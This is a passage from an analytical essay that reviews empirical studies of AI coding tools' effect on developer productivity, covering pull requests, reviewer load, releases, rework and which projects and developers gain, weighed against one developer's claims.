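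The data had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, and that its estimates probably understated the gain. But it considered the data very weak evidence for the size of that gain.

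This result supports Browne's view that newer models changed what AI could do for developers. It can't confirm gains as large as those he describes, because the experiment tended to miss people like him, who do nearly everything with agents. The experiment also began three months before Anthropic released Opus 4.5, so it provides little evidence about the models that impressed him most.

METR has since tried cheaper methods. In a February 2026 note, METR (2026) had an AI model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. The estimates were between 1.5 and 13 times as long as the time staff actually spent. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the time saved, because staff used Claude Code where they expected it to help and would not have done some of the work without it. The person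 with the largest saving ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. That fits Browne's case for parallel agents, but a pattern among seven people can't show that the extra agents caused the saving.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question. One likely reason for the gap is "Cadillac tasks", the term Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) use in *Formal Uplift* for tasks where AI saves far more time than the extra work is worth. Browne's run-once programs may often be Cadillac tasks.

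The survey answers may also be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the perception gap, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

### Does more code mean more finished software?

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, using its code history and AI usage logs. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

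AI may not account for all of that, because other changes at the company could also have raised the count. He and his colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI increased a developer's pull requests by 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and the rest of the gain came with continued use. Two stricter methods gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

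The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and pull requests for new features roughly doubled, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But pull requests that fixed bugs grew faster than those that added features, and it's unclear from the data whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

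The total number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI review bots rose from about 19% to 84%.

These figures support Browne's concession in May 2026 that AI-written pull requests burden reviewers, but they don't settle whether his advice to review code more than once is worth the time. The company moved in the opposite direction from that advice, and the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. However, that measure misses outages, hidden defects and the loss of understanding that worries him. Spending was again a poor measure of output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly Claude Code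 spending per developer rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was keen on AI and set no limit on its use. They did not measure what the added code achieved. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) comes closer to measuring this by following the work through to releases, the packaged versions of a program that developers publish for others to use.

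They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public activity with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. They compared each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because a developer who appears not to use AI now might be using it privately. The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, and the agents in the last column work under the developer's supervision.

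| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The study's headline increase of about 180% in commits is the sum of the two columns and the commits written by agents working on their own. The corresponding figure for releases is 30%, which excludes these agents because they cannot publish a release by themselves.

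Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage needs both the output of the stage before and human effort, such as testing or review. If output at one stage rises by a factor G and human effort at the next stays fixed, output there rises by a factor of:

(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. With that figure, the formula gives a 54% increase in files changed, close to the 51% observed. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%, because that stage also depends on human work. The model was fitted to the autocomplete figures, and supervised agents did better in the middle stages than it predicts, probably because agents help with more than writing code.

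App stores show a similar pattern. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users never found them. Either way, Browne's argument that a side project can now do what once needed a startup is easier to believe about building software than about finding users.

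The comparison isn't a randomized trial, and people may adopt tools when they're about to get busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, also made 23% more commits over the same period after adoption. That is far below the 109% for supervised agents, but it suggests some of the apparent gain may come from timing. The study also covers only public projects, and its release figure covers only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool. The release figure therefore misses first releases by newcomers and most programs people write for themselves, including the run-once programs behind Browne's strongest argument.

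The results are another reason not to treat Browne's count of merged pull requests as a count of finished software. They also partly support his view that the way teams work is holding them back. Demirer told Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the findings reflect workflows designed before AI, and he recommended smaller teams with more people working on the later stages.

### Which projects and developers gain?

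In *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?*, Denisov-Blanch (2025) presented results from a Stanford group with access to the code histories of more than 600 companies. The group built a model to measure useful functionality instead of counting commits. The model scores each code change roughly as a panel of 10 to 15 expert engineers would, and the group used it to track teams' output over time.

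The group also separated new work from rework, meaning changes to code written very recently. AI raised output by about 30% to 40%, but repairing that new code reduced the average gain to about 15% to 20%. For example, a team that used to produce 100 units of work a month might produce 135 with AI, but 17 of those would be repairs, leaving 118.

The gains also varied with the work, according to figures from 136 teams in 27 companies.

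| Type of work | New project | Existing project |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | 30–40% | 15–20% |
| Complex tasks | 10–15% | 0–10% |

Some teams became slower, particularly on complex tasks. AI helped little with less popular languages such as Haskell (the language of one compiler that METR's participants maintained) and could slow down complex work in them. Denisov-Blanch called the figures rough guidelines. He said that the scoring model agreed well with expert panels but gave no figure for the agreement. The figures also describe tools available by 2025, so the percentages may be more out of date than the differences between kinds of work.

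A study co-written by Denisov-Blanch found a similar difference with later tools at the researchers' company. Adopting AI raised pull requests by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The study used different data and a different measure, but it isn't fully independent support because Denisov-Blanch worked on it. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference.

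METR's second experiment fits this pattern less well. Its new participants included people from smaller and younger projects, yet their estimated speedup was smaller than that of the returning developers. The two confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

The evidence on project age makes Browne's success with Lakebed, a new project, more believable. Denisov-Blanch also expected gains on personal projects to be much larger than those he measured in companies.

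It is less clear who gains most. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combined early field experiments with AI autocomplete, covering 4,867 developers. Those with the tool completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. In the GitHub study, supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. But an expert who spends most of the week on private code would look inactive in that study. Research by He and colleagues found no significant difference in gains between junior and senior engineers.

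Browne's claim that experienced engineers can produce more with agents is therefore well supported, at least as measured by pull requests. There is much weaker evidence that their experience makes them gain more than others, and the autocomplete experiments suggest the opposite. Those experiments fit better with his argument that AI raises the floor for weaker engineers.

None of these studies directly tested skill with AI tools. At the company He and colleagues studied, heavier users gained more, but productive developers may simply use AI more. The models also improved during the same months. He and colleagues tested for a jump in August 2025, a month with no model release in their analysis, and found one as large as those after releases. They therefore could not separate the effect of better models from the effect of practice.

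Demirer and colleagues found a clearer sign that the models affected the gain in commits. They followed people who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The gain fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Steady learning alone would not produce that pattern. Early autocomplete users, whose underlying model did not change during the period studied, showed no later rise.

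That supports Browne's account of distinct eras, and his March 2025 view that people who waited to adopt AI might not lose much. It fits less well with his claim that the trouble with AI coding is process, not technology, since a better model seems to have made a large difference within weeks. It also makes lack of practice a less convincing explanation for the slowdown METR originally found. In the talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker (2025) also doubted that explanation, though he said there was evidence on both sides about whether the participants had used AI poorly.
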